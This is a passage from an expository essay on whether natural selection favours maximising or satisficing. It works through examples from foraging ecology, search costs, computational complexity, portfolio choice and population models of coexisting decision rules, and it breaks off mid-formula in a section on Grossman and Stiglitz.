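### How much difference shared risk makes

The contrast between shared and independent risk depends partly on how a model treats time. The examples above assume separate generations. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, describe a 2013 model by Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes in which animals reproduce continuously and age affects neither births nor deaths. There the contrast disappears. Over a very short period a population grows only slightly, and the logarithm is almost linear over such small changes, so variation barely lowers long-run growth. For example, if a population grows by either 1 or 4 per cent a day, its long-run growth is 2.49 per cent a day, almost the same as the average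 of 2.5. If it multiplies by either 1 or 4 in a generation, the long-run factor is 2, compared with an average of 2.5.

Robson and Larry Samuelson replied in 2019 that the contrast generally returns when fertility or mortality depends on age. If animals must mature before they can breed, the delay has much the same effect as separate generations. In most of these cases, shared risk is worse for a type than comparable independent risk. Since few animals can breed from birth, Robson's original model is probably closer to reality on this point.

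Robson and Robalino also report an experiment that Robalino carried out with Ryan Oprea. Each subject stacked up to 50 boxes, knowing that a laser would then fire at a random height. The subject earned a fixed sum per box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit. Someone who cares only about average earnings should stack 25 boxes, but subjects who played alone stacked 19.5 on average.

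In one shared version, the subject's choice also set the height of 30 other people's stacks, and the same laser decided everyone's earnings. Subjects took less risk than they did alone. They might have been reluctant to gamble with other people's money, so in another version each subject chose only for herself, while the same laser also decided the others' results. Subjects still took less risk than they did alone. When the researchers hung a subject's stack from the ceiling, so that she tended to win when the others lost, her choices did not differ significantly from those she made alone.

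A person whose utility depends only on her own earnings would make the same choice in every version, because her own chances are the same. Subjects departed from this only slightly. In the version where they chose for everyone, the exponent in their estimated utility function fell by 0.012 from an average of 0.74, or about a fifth of a box. Robson and Robalino compare this change to the difference in risk aversion between men and women. The result also fits Curry's account, since someone who cares about relative success gains more from winning when others lose. It therefore counts against expected utility based only on one's own money, but not against every form of the theory.

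### When a hungry animal should gamble

Animals may also take risks because they need a minimum amount of food. Suppose a small bird must eat 100 seeds by dusk to survive the night. One feeding place yields 90 seeds for certain, and another yields 60 or 120 with equal chances. Both yield 90 on average, but the bird will die if it takes the certain amount and has an even chance of surviving if it gambles. On a warmer night, when it needs only 80 seeds, the certain amount keeps it alive and the gamble may kill it.

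In 1981 David Stephens turned this reasoning into the energy-budget rule. An animal should prefer variable food if its expected intake falls short of its needs, and steady food if intake exceeds them. Like the house seller with a fixed threshold, a bird that follows the rule in this example satisfies the axioms, even though it seeks risk on cold nights and avoids it on warm ones. But the bird's survival depends on meeting its threshold, so selection would not favour replacing this rule with one that maximises average intake.

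In *Risk-sensitivity* (1990), Thomas Caraco and colleagues tested the rule by letting yellow-eyed juncos, which are small songbirds, choose between a fixed number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. The birds preferred the fixed number at 19°C, when they could expect to meet their energy needs, and the variable number at 1°C, when they could not.

Later evidence has been less favourable to the energy-budget rule. Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson (1996), in *Risky Theories*, reviewed experiments on many species and found that animals usually avoided variation in the amount of food but preferred variation in how long they waited for it, which the rule does not predict. Hunger changed their preferences in some experiments but not in others. The preference for variable waits would make sense if animals value food in inverse proportion to the delay. An equal chance of waiting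 2 or 10 seconds is then worth (1/2 + 1/10)/2 = 0.30, while a certain wait of 6 seconds is worth only 0.17. The energy-budget rule makes sense for an animal close to starvation, but it seems to explain only a limited part of how animals respond to risk.

### Choices that only look inconsistent

John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston argue in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) that animals can violate transitivity while maximising their food intake. This can happen when an animal's current options indicate what food it will find later.

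Suppose that a bird can eat a berry (2 units of energy, one minute), a seed head (4 units, three minutes) or a nut (5 units, four minutes). If it chooses a quicker food, it can spend the time saved collecting another 1.5 units a minute in rich places, but only 0.5 in poor ones. If berries and nuts occur together only in rich places, the bird should choose the berry over the nut, because a berry and three more minutes of feeding yield 6.5 units, against 5 for the nut. If the other pairs occur only in poor places, it should choose the nut over the seed head (5 units against 4.5) and the seed head over the berry (4 against 3).

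The bird prefers berries to nuts, nuts to seed heads, and seed heads to berries. No ranking of the three foods can reproduce these choices, but each one maximises the energy the bird collects. The cycle disappears if we describe each option by both the food and the place, so that a berry in a rich place is a different option from a berry in a poor one. An experimenter who offers the foods in a laboratory may not know which places the animal associates with each pair, and may wrongly conclude that its choices are inconsistent. The animal may also make real mistakes there, because the pairs no longer indicate what its surroundings are like.

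### Why animals want food rather than offspring

Even where selection favours expected offspring, an animal need not care about offspring as such. Robson and Robalino explain why inherited wants can work better. Suppose one food leads to 2 offspring with probability two thirds and 1 otherwise, and another food has these chances reversed. An animal that tries each food once and sticks with the one that produced more offspring, tossing a coin if they tie, will pick the better food only two thirds of the time. An animal that inherits a taste shaped by the results of many ancestors' choices will pick the better food every time. It leaves 1.67 offspring on average, compared with 1.56 for the animal that experiments.

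An animal does not inherit knowledge of where to find food this week, so it must learn that for itself. Robson (2001) shows in *Why would nature give individuals utility functions?* that a suitable utility function combined with a simple rule of thumb can lead to the best choice even when the probabilities are unknown. The rule uses no beliefs about those probabilities. An animal that follows it would be another as-if maximiser.

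An agent's feelings may mislead it about the consequences of its choices. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, assume that pleasure can be only so strong and that an agent may confuse options that feel nearly the same. The agent then makes fewer mistakes if its feelings change most sharply over the range of outcomes it is likely to face. That range shifts after an important choice, so it helps if the agent's feelings adjust. But if the agent foresaw the adjustment, it would give too little weight to the lasting benefits of the earlier choice. Selection can therefore favour agents who do not foresee it. Robson and Samuelson use the model to interpret the finding that people expect to be much happier if they move to California, although residents are no happier than anyone else. In the model, an agent with such false expectations makes choices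 that are better for its fitness than one who correctly predicts how it will feel.

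## Whether maximising costs too much to last

An animal that inherits a taste for the right food does not have to spend time and energy working out what to eat. Defenders of satisficing have often relied on such decision costs, meaning the time, energy, money or computation spent on reaching a choice. If the decision cost of finding the best option is greater than the value of the improvement, selection should remove agents who insist on finding it.

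### Simon's hungry organism

In 1956, a year after he wrote about the house seller, Simon described an organism whose only need is food. It lives in a maze of branching paths, with food at a few of the junctions. After a meal it rests. When it gets hungry, it wanders at random until it sees food, then goes straight there. Simon later retold the model as a story, which a website published in 2020 as *a short story by herbert simon*. Its hero, Hugo, lives in a castle whose rooms have glass doors. When he is hungry, he looks through each door in turn for a room with food on the table.

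Let p be the share of junctions that have food, d the number of paths leading on from each junction, v the number of junctions the organism can see ahead, and H the number of moves it can make between meals without starving. Each move brings about dᵛ new junctions into view, and the organism must see food while it still has v moves left to reach it. Its chance of finding food in time is therefore

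1 − (1 − p)^((H − v) · dᵛ).

Suppose one junction in a thousand has food, four paths lead on from each, and the organism can see three junctions ahead and go 100 moves without eating. Each move reveals 64 new junctions, so it has a 6 per cent chance of revealing food. The organism must see food within 97 moves to reach it in time, and the chance that it won't is 0.2 per cent. If it could see only two junctions ahead, it would starve 21 per cent of the time. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a computer simulation loosely based on the paper, also illustrates how much sight and direct movement matter when food is rare.

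A simple rule is enough here because the food is scattered at random. No direction is more promising than another, so calculation would not help the organism choose where to go. It sees food after 16 moves on average and can rest for most of the time between meals. If it also needs water, it can look for whichever it will run out of first, without deciding how much food a drink is worth.

In a passage about this paper from his autobiography, quoted by Collins in *Simon's Models of My Life*, Simon argues that natural selection "postulates satisficing, not optimizing", because survivors only have to be fitter than the competitors they defeat. But competitors can change how fit an organism has to be. If they eat half the food in the maze, the organism's risk of starving before its next meal rises from 0.2 to 4.5 per cent, and its chance of living through 100 meals falls from 82 to 1 per cent.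 A rival that sees four junctions ahead would hardly ever starve, even with half the food gone. Simon's model shows that an organism can live without maximising, but it contains no rivals, so it cannot show that such an organism would survive competition.

### How long to keep looking

Simon's organism can take the first food it sees because all its meals are alike. When options differ in quality, an organism may do better by passing some of them over. Suppose each option's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each look at a new option reduces the final payoff by 0.02.

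A satisficer with aspiration level t accepts the first option worth at least t. The accepted option is worth (1 + t)/2 on average, halfway between t and 1. A fraction 1 − t of all options are acceptable, so finding one takes 1/(1 − t) looks on average. The satisficer's average net gain is

(1 + t)/2 − 0.02/(1 − t).

The slope of this expression is 1/2 − 0.02/(1 − t)², which is zero when (1 − t)² = 0.04, or t = 0.8. Someone else might decide in advance to inspect n options and take the best. The best option is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so the net gain is n/(n + 1) − 0.02n, which is highest at n = 6.

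| Rule | Value of the chosen option | Cost of looking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first option worth 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Accept the first option worth 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Accept the first option worth 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Inspect six, take the best | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Inspect twenty, take the best | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

An agent that examines all twenty options does much worse than a satisficer with any of the three thresholds. With fifty options it would lose money. Examining six is better but still wasteful, because the agent keeps looking even if the first option is worth 0.99.

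Aiming for the best option is also expensive when the searcher knows nothing about the values in advance. In the "secretary problem", which Artinger and colleagues discuss, options arrive in random order and the searcher cannot return to an earlier one. To maximise the chance of getting the best, the searcher should let the first 37 per cent go by and then take the first option that beats them all. With 100 options and a cost of 0.02 per look, the searcher would spend 0.74 before this rule allowed any option to be accepted.

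### Who chooses the threshold

The satisficer with a threshold of 0.8 does best in this search, and we found that threshold by maximising. George Stigler brought such calculations into economics in 1961 with a model in which a buyer compares prices at several shops and should stop when the expected saving from another visit no longer covers its cost. Many economists concluded that satisficing is just maximising when search is costly. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor, quoted in Callebaut's *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution* (2007), rejects this view but summarises it as the claim that satisficing is a theory of search that includes the costs of computation, so Simon's whole programme is "just a minor tweak" to the theory of optimal search. *We Are Optimizers* likewise treats the instrumental satisficer, who stops searching in order to save time, as an optimiser.

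Simon knew that a threshold could be optimal, because he had worked out the optimal acceptance price for the house seller himself. He objected that the seller would need almost complete knowledge of the probabilities of all future offers to find it. In the search example, someone who assumes that values go up to 1, when they only go up to 0.7, will set a threshold of 0.8 and never stop looking, but a satisficer who lowers the aspiration level after repeated failures will eventually accept something.

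Finding the best threshold also takes effort. Suppose a person habitually accepts the first option worth at least 0.6, and calculating the best threshold would take effort worth 0.30. The calculation would add 0.05 to the gain from each search, so it is worthwhile only if she will search more than six times. But she can't know that it would add 0.05 until she has done it. She could first estimate whether the calculation is worthwhile, but that takes effort too, and she would have to decide whether the estimate is worth making. Winter made this objection in 1964. In a passage that Callebaut quotes, he wrote that treating satisficing as optimal search serves "merely to push the crucial problem back a stage". John Conlisk set out the regress again in a 1996 survey of bounded rationality. Each attempt to account for the effort of solving a problem creates a new problem, usually harder than the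 one before.

Barton Lipman showed in 1991 that the regress need not undermine the theory. In his model an agent chooses how to decide, how to decide how to decide, and so on without end, and under certain conditions we can describe the whole sequence as one optimal choice from a sufficiently rich set of options. This helps economists who want a consistent description of a limited agent, but it does not give the agent a way to find the optimum. According to Callebaut, the philosopher Jon Elster concluded in 1979 that calculation has to stop somewhere with an unsupported choice, and might as well stop close to the action itself.

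Selection can also stop the regress, because it can find the best threshold by trial and error, without anyone calculating it. If the members of a population inherit thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 or 0.9, and net gains determine growth, the type with a threshold of 0.8 will displace the others because it has the highest net gain. Its members are as-if maximisers, and the regress is no objection to that description because it applies only to agents who deliberate.

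Inherited thresholds can perform poorly when conditions change. If the cost of a look rises from 0.02 to 0.08, the best threshold drops to 0.6, which yields a net gain of 0.60. An agent that keeps the old threshold of 0.8 gets 0.50. An agent that can recalculate for less than 0.10 per search will therefore do better than one that follows the inherited rule, at least until selection has adjusted the rule. Calculation is most valuable where conditions change often and in ways the agent can recognise.

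An agent may also base its threshold on its needs. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, give the example of an animal that must find food about every second day and so looks for a feeding ground that succeeds at least half the time. They analyse the scoring rule described earlier, which favours familiar options if those are good enough and neglected ones if no option is. They prove that an agent using this rule will, after enough trials, always choose an option above its threshold if one exists.

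Such an animal may still settle for a mediocre place. If three feeding grounds yield a meal on 30, 60 and 80 per cent of days, an animal with an aspiration level of 50 per cent may stay at the second and miss about 200 meals in 1,000 days compared with the best. With a level of 70 per cent, it would eventually settle at the best ground. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi argue that its total loss would then stay below a fixed limit however long it lived, whereas without prior knowledge of the options the loss must keep growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of trials. Their proof relies on some approximations, which they checked by simulation. The animal would also need to know in advance a level between the success rates of the best and second-best grounds, which it cannot learn from its hunger.

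### Problems too large to solve

In the search example we can find the best threshold with a line of algebra, but other problems may be too large for anyone to solve exactly. In computational complexity theory, a problem is intractable if no method can solve every case of it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. Computer scientists believe that many important problems are intractable, although nobody has proved it.

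A common example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Artinger and colleagues note that there are more than 10⁶² routes through 50 cities, and recommend rules such as always going to the nearest city not yet visited. But the shortest route can sometimes be found without checking every one. In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson found the shortest tour of 49 American cities, largely by hand, by ruling out vast numbers of routes at once. When cities are scattered at random, going to the nearest one typically gives a trip about a quarter longer than the shortest. A haulier who used this rule would struggle to compete with a rival who bought better software, even though the software might not find the best route for every very large set of deliveries.

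So complexity limits the satisficer's rivals too, and some shortcuts are still better than others. Callebaut reports Bendor's comparison of two games. Adults play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a theory of perfect players and a theory of limited ones predict the same moves. In chess nobody plays perfectly, and the player who comes closer to perfect play wins.

In his 2022 work on computationally tractable choice, Modibo Camara considers an agent who makes many related choices under risk, and requires only that she can make them in a reasonable number of steps. He shows that if she also maximises expected utility, she must behave roughly as if she had split the problem into parts and decided each on its own. The result depends on widely held but unproven assumptions about which problems are hard.

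Splitting a problem into parts can save a lot of work. Someone who can accept or refuse each of 60 possible investments has about 10¹⁸ combinations to compare. A computer that checked a billion a second would need over 36 years. If the value of each investment does not depend on the others, she can make 60 separate decisions instead.

Maximising is harder when the values of options depend on each other. Suppose a chain wants to open 100 shops on sites chosen from 1,000, so that as many people as possible live near one. If it judges each site separately, it may put all its shops in the same city centre, where they serve the same customers. It could instead choose the sites one at a time, always adding the one that reaches the most people who do not yet have a shop nearby. This takes about 95,000 comparisons, whereas there are more than 10¹³⁹ possible sets of sites. Mathematicians proved in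 the 1970s that this method reaches at least 63 per cent as many people as the best set would.

Camara shows that an agent with an objective of this kind can do better on that objective by using a shortcut that violates the axioms than by insisting on satisfying them. This is a stronger result than that thinking takes time. When the agent cannot compute the best choice under her true objective, she may have to choose between pursuing it approximately and being consistent. Selection depends on results, so it would favour the approximate rule unless competitors found a way to exploit the inconsistency.

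### Learning from too little data

Even unlimited computation does not help an agent who lacks information. Suppose the bettor with the 60 per cent coin, whose best stake was 20 per cent of his wealth, doesn't know the probability. He watches 25 tosses and stakes whatever would be best if the observed frequency were the true one.

He has a 15 per cent chance of seeing 18 or more heads, in which case he stakes at least 44 per cent of his money and steadily loses money. He has another 15 per cent chance of seeing 12 or fewer, in which case he does not bet. A second bettor ignores the tosses and always stakes 10 per cent. The first bettor does better only if he has seen 14, 15 or 16 heads, so the second has the higher growth rate 54 per cent of the time.

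Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance, and Artinger and colleagues use it to explain why simple rules often predict well. A method's average squared error is the sum of its squared bias (its systematic error), its variance (how much its answers change from one sample to another) and noise that no method can remove. The second bettor's stake is always 10 percentage points too low, so its squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. The first bettor's estimate has almost no bias, but the variance of his stake after n tosses is 0.96/n, or 0.038 for 25 tosses. He needs about 96 tosses to match the second bettor's error, and with 1,000 he will almost certainly do better.

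The second bettor was lucky that his habit suited the coin. With a fair coin, he would slowly lose his money. A careful expected-utility maximiser would also avoid the first bettor's mistake. If he knew that strongly biased coins are rare, he would not conclude from 18 heads in 25 tosses that the coin lands heads 72% of the time, and he would stake less. The example counts against maximisers who treat estimates as facts, but not against a Bayesian with reasonable initial beliefs.

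Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal found a large effect of this kind in financial data. In 2009 they compared the simple rule of putting 1/N of one's money into each of N assets with 14 more sophisticated models. Most of these were versions of mean-variance optimisation, including several designed to reduce estimation error. Using seven sets of monthly returns, they estimated the models each month from the previous ten years of data, formed the portfolios, and recorded how the portfolios performed the following month.

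None of the 14 models consistently did better than equal weights. In a dataset covering sectors of the American stock market, the portfolio that was optimal in hindsight had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38. (The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the safe interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns.) Equal weights achieved 0.19, and the portfolio that an optimiser could have chosen at the time, using past data, achieved 0.08. With 25 assets, the optimiser must estimate 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances. DeMiguel and his colleagues calculated that, in a market like the American one, basic mean-variance optimisation would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

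Later researchers argued that the comparison was unfair to optimisation. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in 2010 that no sensible investor would predict returns from such short samples. In their tests, optimised portfolios based on longer histories or on simple, plausible assumptions did better than equal weights. Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou found in 2011 that combining equal weights with optimised ones usually did better than using either alone. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek showed in 2012 that the original design had produced extreme positions and heavy trading, and that less aggressive methods could beat equal weights even after trading costs. The original finding therefore holds for naive optimisation with ten years of data, but is much less secure for better methods.

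As Artinger and colleagues point out, equal weighting is also not satisficing, because it uses neither an aspiration level nor a search. They report similar findings for rules that do stop early, such as "take-the-best", which compares two options on the most informative attribute and looks at the next only if they tie. Across 20 datasets on subjects ranging from school dropout rates to property prices, multiple regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best predicted new ones more accurately. Özgür Şimşek and Marcus Buckmann compared methods on 63 datasets and found that simple rules did well when data were scarce but lost their advantage as the samples grew. An agent who faces the same environment for long enough should therefore do better with a more flexible method.

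### What a better brain costs

Biologists have measured some of the drawbacks of cognition by breeding animals for it. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki gave fruit flies two fruit-flavoured jellies to choose between when laying eggs. They first made one jelly bitter with quinine. Later they offered both without quinine, and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the jelly that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which jelly had been bitter therefore left more descendants, and over the generations the selected populations became better at learning.

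Mery and Kawecki (2003) raised larvae from the selected and unselected populations in competition with larvae of another strain. When food was short, larvae from the better-learning populations survived less well than those from the unselected populations. The larvae did not have to learn anything in this test, so having the ability lowered their survival whether or not they used it.

In a study published in 2013, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies. After two generations, the two groups differed in brain size by about 9 per cent. Large-brained females did better in a test of learning to distinguish numbers of objects. But large-brained fish had smaller guts, by 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females, and produced 19 per cent fewer offspring in their first brood. The same researchers later put guppies in artificial streams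 with a predator. Large-brained females survived better than small-brained females, but large-brained males did not survive better than small-brained males.

These experiments support a premise of the cost argument, that selection does not increase cognitive ability indefinitely. They are weaker evidence about satisficing, because a satisficer also has to remember what it has tried, so a fly that remembers which jelly was bitter need not be maximising. The drawbacks they found also don't show that the animals ended up with less than the best amount of cognition. If a bigger brain helps a guppy escape predators but reduces its brood, selection should favour the brain size that leaves the most offspring once both effects are counted.

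### The ecologists' dispute over foraging

Ecologists have argued about the same distinction since the 1980s, usually using feeding or mating animals as examples. In 1980 Anthony Janetos compared ways a female might choose a mate, and concluded that inspecting several males and taking the best was better than accepting the first above a fixed threshold. He left out what a female loses by searching. Leslie Real included this loss in 1990 and reached the opposite conclusion, for the same reason that a threshold of 0.8 beat the best of six in the search example.

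In 1981 Janetos and Blaine Cole argued that animals may be "imperfectly optimal", because a simple rule can come so close to the best possible behaviour that a more complicated one is not worth having. The standard model of feeding in patches illustrates this. A bird collects seeds more slowly as it empties a patch, and must decide when to fly to the next. Eric Charnov showed in 1976 that the bird gets the most food if it leaves when its rate of intake falls to the average rate for the whole habitat, counting time spent flying between patches.

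Suppose the bird collects 60t/(t + 4) seeds in t minutes, and the flight to the next patch takes nine minutes. Staying six minutes is best and yields 2.40 seeds a minute. Staying four minutes or nine yields 2.31, which is 4 per cent less. A bird that habitually stays somewhere between four and nine minutes can't gain more than 4 per cent by becoming an exact optimiser, so selection will not favour a brain that uses more than 4 per cent of the bird's food to do the calculation.

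But a 4 per cent loss of food is not negligible if the exact rule has few drawbacks. If offspring are proportional to food, a type that always stays nine minutes will fall from half the population to under 2 per cent in about 100 generations when it competes with an otherwise identical type that stays exactly six. Janetos and Cole's argument requires the better rule to have greater drawbacks, and how much greater they are is an empirical question.

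In 1992 David Ward and Leon Blaustein urged ecologists to test satisficing models against optimal foraging theory. According to Callebaut, more data contradicted the theory's numerical predictions than supported them, but its defenders could usually make the model fit by adding another factor. Peter Nonacs and Lawrence Dill replied in 1993 that a model of the global optimum is "not so much a predictor of nature as a definition of nature". On this view, when an animal departs from the predicted behaviour, the biologist has left something out of the model, such as the risk of being eaten, and can use the idea of an optimum to guide the search for it.

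This reply protects optimality from refutation, but if every departure counts as evidence of an unknown drawback, the statement that animals optimise does not exclude any behaviour. Individual models still make testable predictions. One that includes predators, for example, predicts that an animal will leave a dangerous patch sooner than a safe one with the same food. Callebaut reports the biologist Richard Lewontin's observation that an optimum is always the best of some specified set of alternatives. Anyone who claims that selection has produced the optimum must therefore state which alternatives were available.

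Satisficing models have a similar weakness, because an unmeasured aspiration level can also explain almost anything. In 2005, Yohay Carmel and Yakov Ben-Haim tried to compare the two approaches directly by modelling a forager that wants to be as sure as possible of getting enough food when it does not know how good other patches are. Such an animal should stay in a patch longer than it would under Charnov's rule, and many of the studies they reviewed fitted this prediction. But Nonacs had already shown in 2001 that an optimising animal should also stay longer if moving between patches is dangerous or if its behaviour depends on how hungry it is. Long stays therefore do not show whether the animal satisfices.

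Some animals leave too early rather than stay too long. Killeen, Palombo and colleagues, in *Bayesian Analysis of Foraging by Pigeons (Columba livia)*, gave pigeons two keys to peck, only one of which could produce food on any trial. The best strategy was to start with the key more likely to produce food, stay for a fixed time, and then alternate evenly between the two. The pigeons left the first key too early and after varying times, and their later choices were biased. They were clearly not following the optimal strategy, but an animal that switches at irregular intervals is not obviously using a fixed aspiration level either. It is easier to rule out a particular optimum than to show what the animal does instead.

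### Which maximisers the costs remove

Decision costs make literal maximising a losing strategy, because a literal maximiser examines everything and computes the best option regardless of those costs. In the search example, it gets 0.55 from twenty options while a satisficer can get 0.80, and the gap widens as the number of options grows. Few economists ever thought this kind of maximiser would survive.

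The costs of maximising do not put an agent at a disadvantage if it maximises what is left after subtracting them. No rule can beat the best rule once all costs are included, because a rule that did would itself be the best. This is true by definition, so we cannot use it to predict what survivors do until someone specifies the costs and the available rules. Simon proposed something close to this in 1955, when he wanted to make the properties of the choosing organism part of the definition of rational behaviour. He disagreed with Stigler's followers over whether the organism solves the resulting maximisation problem or merely uses a rule that works.

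The two views predict different responses to a change in costs. If the cost of a look rises from 0.02 to 0.08, a searcher who maximises net gain will lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, while one who follows a fixed habit will leave it unchanged. People do respond to some such changes. According to Artinger and colleagues, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson found in 1988 that people switch to simpler strategies under time pressure. This fits the view that people maximise net of costs, but they could also have learned that quick methods work better when time is short.

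Subtracting a penalty for computation from the pay-off does not account for the harm done by estimation error and complexity. The bettor who had seen 25 tosses could compute his stake without effort and still got it wrong. He would have done better with more cautious initial beliefs. Camara's agent has a deeper problem, since satisfying the axioms may prevent her from pursuing her objective well. Among the arguments that maximising is too demanding, Camara's counts most directly against the idea that selection enforces expected-utility maximisation.

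None of this protects satisficers in general. A satisficer with an inherited threshold of 0.6 gets 0.05 less from every search than one with a threshold of 0.8. Someone who calculates the best threshold afresh for each search, which lowers her payoff by 0.03, nets 0.77, enough to displace the first satisficer but not the second. If the calculation lowers her payoff by more than 0.05, she loses to both. Models of how these types spread through a population have to include this reduction explicitly, because their results depend on it.

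## How satisficers and maximisers can coexist

A rule's net gain often depends on how many people follow it, though it does not in the search example. When shoppers look for bargains, for instance, one who accepts the first tolerable price leaves better offers for others to find, so maximisers do best when most shoppers are satisficers.

Let x be the share of maximisers in a population. Suppose a maximiser's wealth grows 5(1 − x) percentage points a year faster because they take the opportunities satisficers leave, but 1 point slower because of the decision cost. The maximisers' net advantage is then 5(1 − x) − 1 points, which is zero when x is 0.8.

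| Share of maximisers | Their advantage if the decision cost is 1 | Their advantage if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| 70 per cent | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| 80 per cent | 0 | +0.5 |
| 90 per cent | −0.5 | 0 |
| 95 per cent | −0.75 | −0.25 |

If f_M and f_S are the growth rates of maximisers and satisficers, the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_M − f_S) = x(1 − x)(4 − 5x).

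While both types are present, x(1 − x) is positive, so the sign of 4 − 5x determines whether the maximisers' share, x, rises or falls. It rises when below 80 per cent and falls when above, so the population returns to a mixture with 80 per cent maximisers after any disturbance that leaves some of each type. In that mixture, maximisers still find better bargains, but their extra gain equals their decision cost. The return is slow, taking about 87 years to halve the remaining gap when the share is close to 80 per cent.

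If the decision cost falls to 0.5, the stable share of maximisers rises to 90 per cent. If it is zero, satisficers die out, but their decline slows because the maximisers' advantage shrinks as there are fewer people to exploit. Starting from half the population, satisficers take about 200 years to fall to 10 per cent and about 2,000 to fall to 1 per cent.

### The conditions for a stable mixture

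Two types coexist stably if each does better than the other when it is rare. Let A(x) be the maximisers' advantage before costs, and k the amount by which their decision cost exceeds the satisficers'. If A falls steadily as x rises, both types survive when

A(1) < k < A(0).

The right-hand inequality means a lone maximiser among satisficers gains more than the k it gives up to maximise. The left-hand one means a lone satisficer among maximisers loses less than the k it saves. In the example, both hold when k lies between 0 and 5. If k is 5 or more, even the first maximiser gains no more than k, and everyone ends up a satisficer.

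Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, derives explicit bounds for a market with two types of trader. "Rational" traders follow disciplined rules, while "boundedly rational" ones rely on emotion, rules of thumb or recent trends. Their fitnesses are

π_R = a + b(1 − x) − κ_R and π_N = c + dx − κ_N,

where x is the share of rational traders, a and c are baseline returns, and κ_R and κ_N are each type's costs. The term b(1 − x) represents profits from trading against other people's mistakes. The term dx represents a benefit in the other direction, since rational traders make it easier to buy and sell and keep prices closer to true values. If b + d is positive, both types survive when

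a − c − d < κ_R − κ_N < a + b − c.

Only the difference in costs matters, so a tax that affects both types equally leaves the mixture unchanged.

In one of Zhang's numerical examples, a and c are equal, b is 1 and d is 0.6. Rational trading costs 0.4 more than boundedly rational trading, and rational traders settle at 37.5 per cent of the market. If cheaper computing removes the cost difference, their share rises to 62.5 per cent. Boundedly rational traders disappear only if rational trading costs at least 0.6 less than theirs. Zhang concludes that algorithmic and AI trading would increase the share of rational traders without necessarily eliminating the rest.

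This conclusion depends on d. When d is zero, as in the bargain example, a rational type that costs no more than its rival takes over. Zhang assumes that rational traders' activity benefits their rivals but does not similarly benefit other rational traders. The model has no prices from which to derive this assumption, and Zhang does not test it against data. Market models with prices can behave differently. In the market for rain securities, Ann gained on Ben at the same average rate however little wealth he had left, so having little wealth did not protect him.

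### When history decides

In the opposite case, each type does better when it is common. Suppose shops publish prices in a comparable form only if enough customers compare them, so that maximisers gain 5x instead of 5(1 − x). With a decision cost of 1, their advantage is 5x − 1, which is zero when they make up 20 per cent of customers. This mixture is unstable. Maximisers take over if they start at 25 per cent but vanish if they start at 15 per cent, even if everything else is the same.

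A small change in cost can now have a large effect. If the cost falls to 0.5, the dividing line moves to 10 per cent, and a population that starts with 15 per cent maximisers ends up with only maximisers. But once maximisers have disappeared, a lower cost doesn't bring them back, because a lone maximiser finds no comparable prices. They return only if enough people start comparing at once or if comparing becomes worthwhile even for one person.

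Zhang's model behaves like this when b + d is negative and the cost difference is in the right range. Zhang suggests that AI trading could produce this case if many traders used similar models and reacted the same way, as quantitative funds did in August 2007. The example seems to point in the other direction, because disciplined traders who crowd into the same positions do worse as they become more common. This favours the rarer type and makes coexistence more likely.

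### Costly optimisers and cheap imitators

People can avoid the time and effort of optimising by copying someone who has already done it. In 1980, John Conlisk modelled a population in which people either optimise or imitate, and imitating takes less effort. The following example, simpler than his model, shows how optimisers and imitators can coexist in a stable mixture.

Suppose one crop earns a farmer $10,000 a year and all others earn nothing. In nine years out of ten, the best crop stays the same. In the tenth, a crop that nobody has grown becomes the best. An optimiser pays $2,500 a year for research and always plants the right crop. An imitator plants what a randomly chosen farmer planted last year.

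If nearly everyone optimises, an imitator is right 90 per cent of the time and earns $9,000 on average, compared with $7,500 for an optimiser. If nearly everyone imitates, hardly anyone notices when the best crop changes, and imitators earn almost nothing. The two types do equally well when a third of farmers optimise. In a typical year, all the optimisers and three quarters of the imitators are then right, or five sixths of all farmers. Imitators are right nine tenths as often as the farmers they copy, which is three quarters of the time, so they also earn $7,500 on average.

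Here both types survive if research costs between $1,000 and $10,000. Below $1,000, imitators lose more by being a year late than they save by not doing research. Within the range, imitators do not make anyone richer in the long run. More farmers imitate until imitating no longer has an advantage, so farmers earn $7,500 on average, the same as if everyone did research.

Jost and Li (2013) modelled two populations whose members meet in pairs and learn either for themselves or by copying. Imitators could spread in a mixed population, but their frequency varied from generation to generation instead of settling. In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, Conlisk (1996) surveyed a wide range of models and concluded that boundedly rational agents may disappear, dominate or coexist with others in the long run.

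### Paying for information

A trader can also copy others without watching them, because prices reflect what other traders know. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz modelled this in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). In their model, the return on a risky asset has one part that traders can pay to learn in advance and another that nobody can predict. Informed traders buy when they receive good news, which raises the price, so uninformed traders can infer some of the news from the price. They cannot infer all of it, because the asset's supply varies at random and a high price may only mean that supply is low.

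As more traders pay, the price reveals more and the advantage of paying shrinks. In the version that Grossman and Stiglitz solve, a trader with risk aversion a values the information at

(1/2a) · ln(V_U/V_I),

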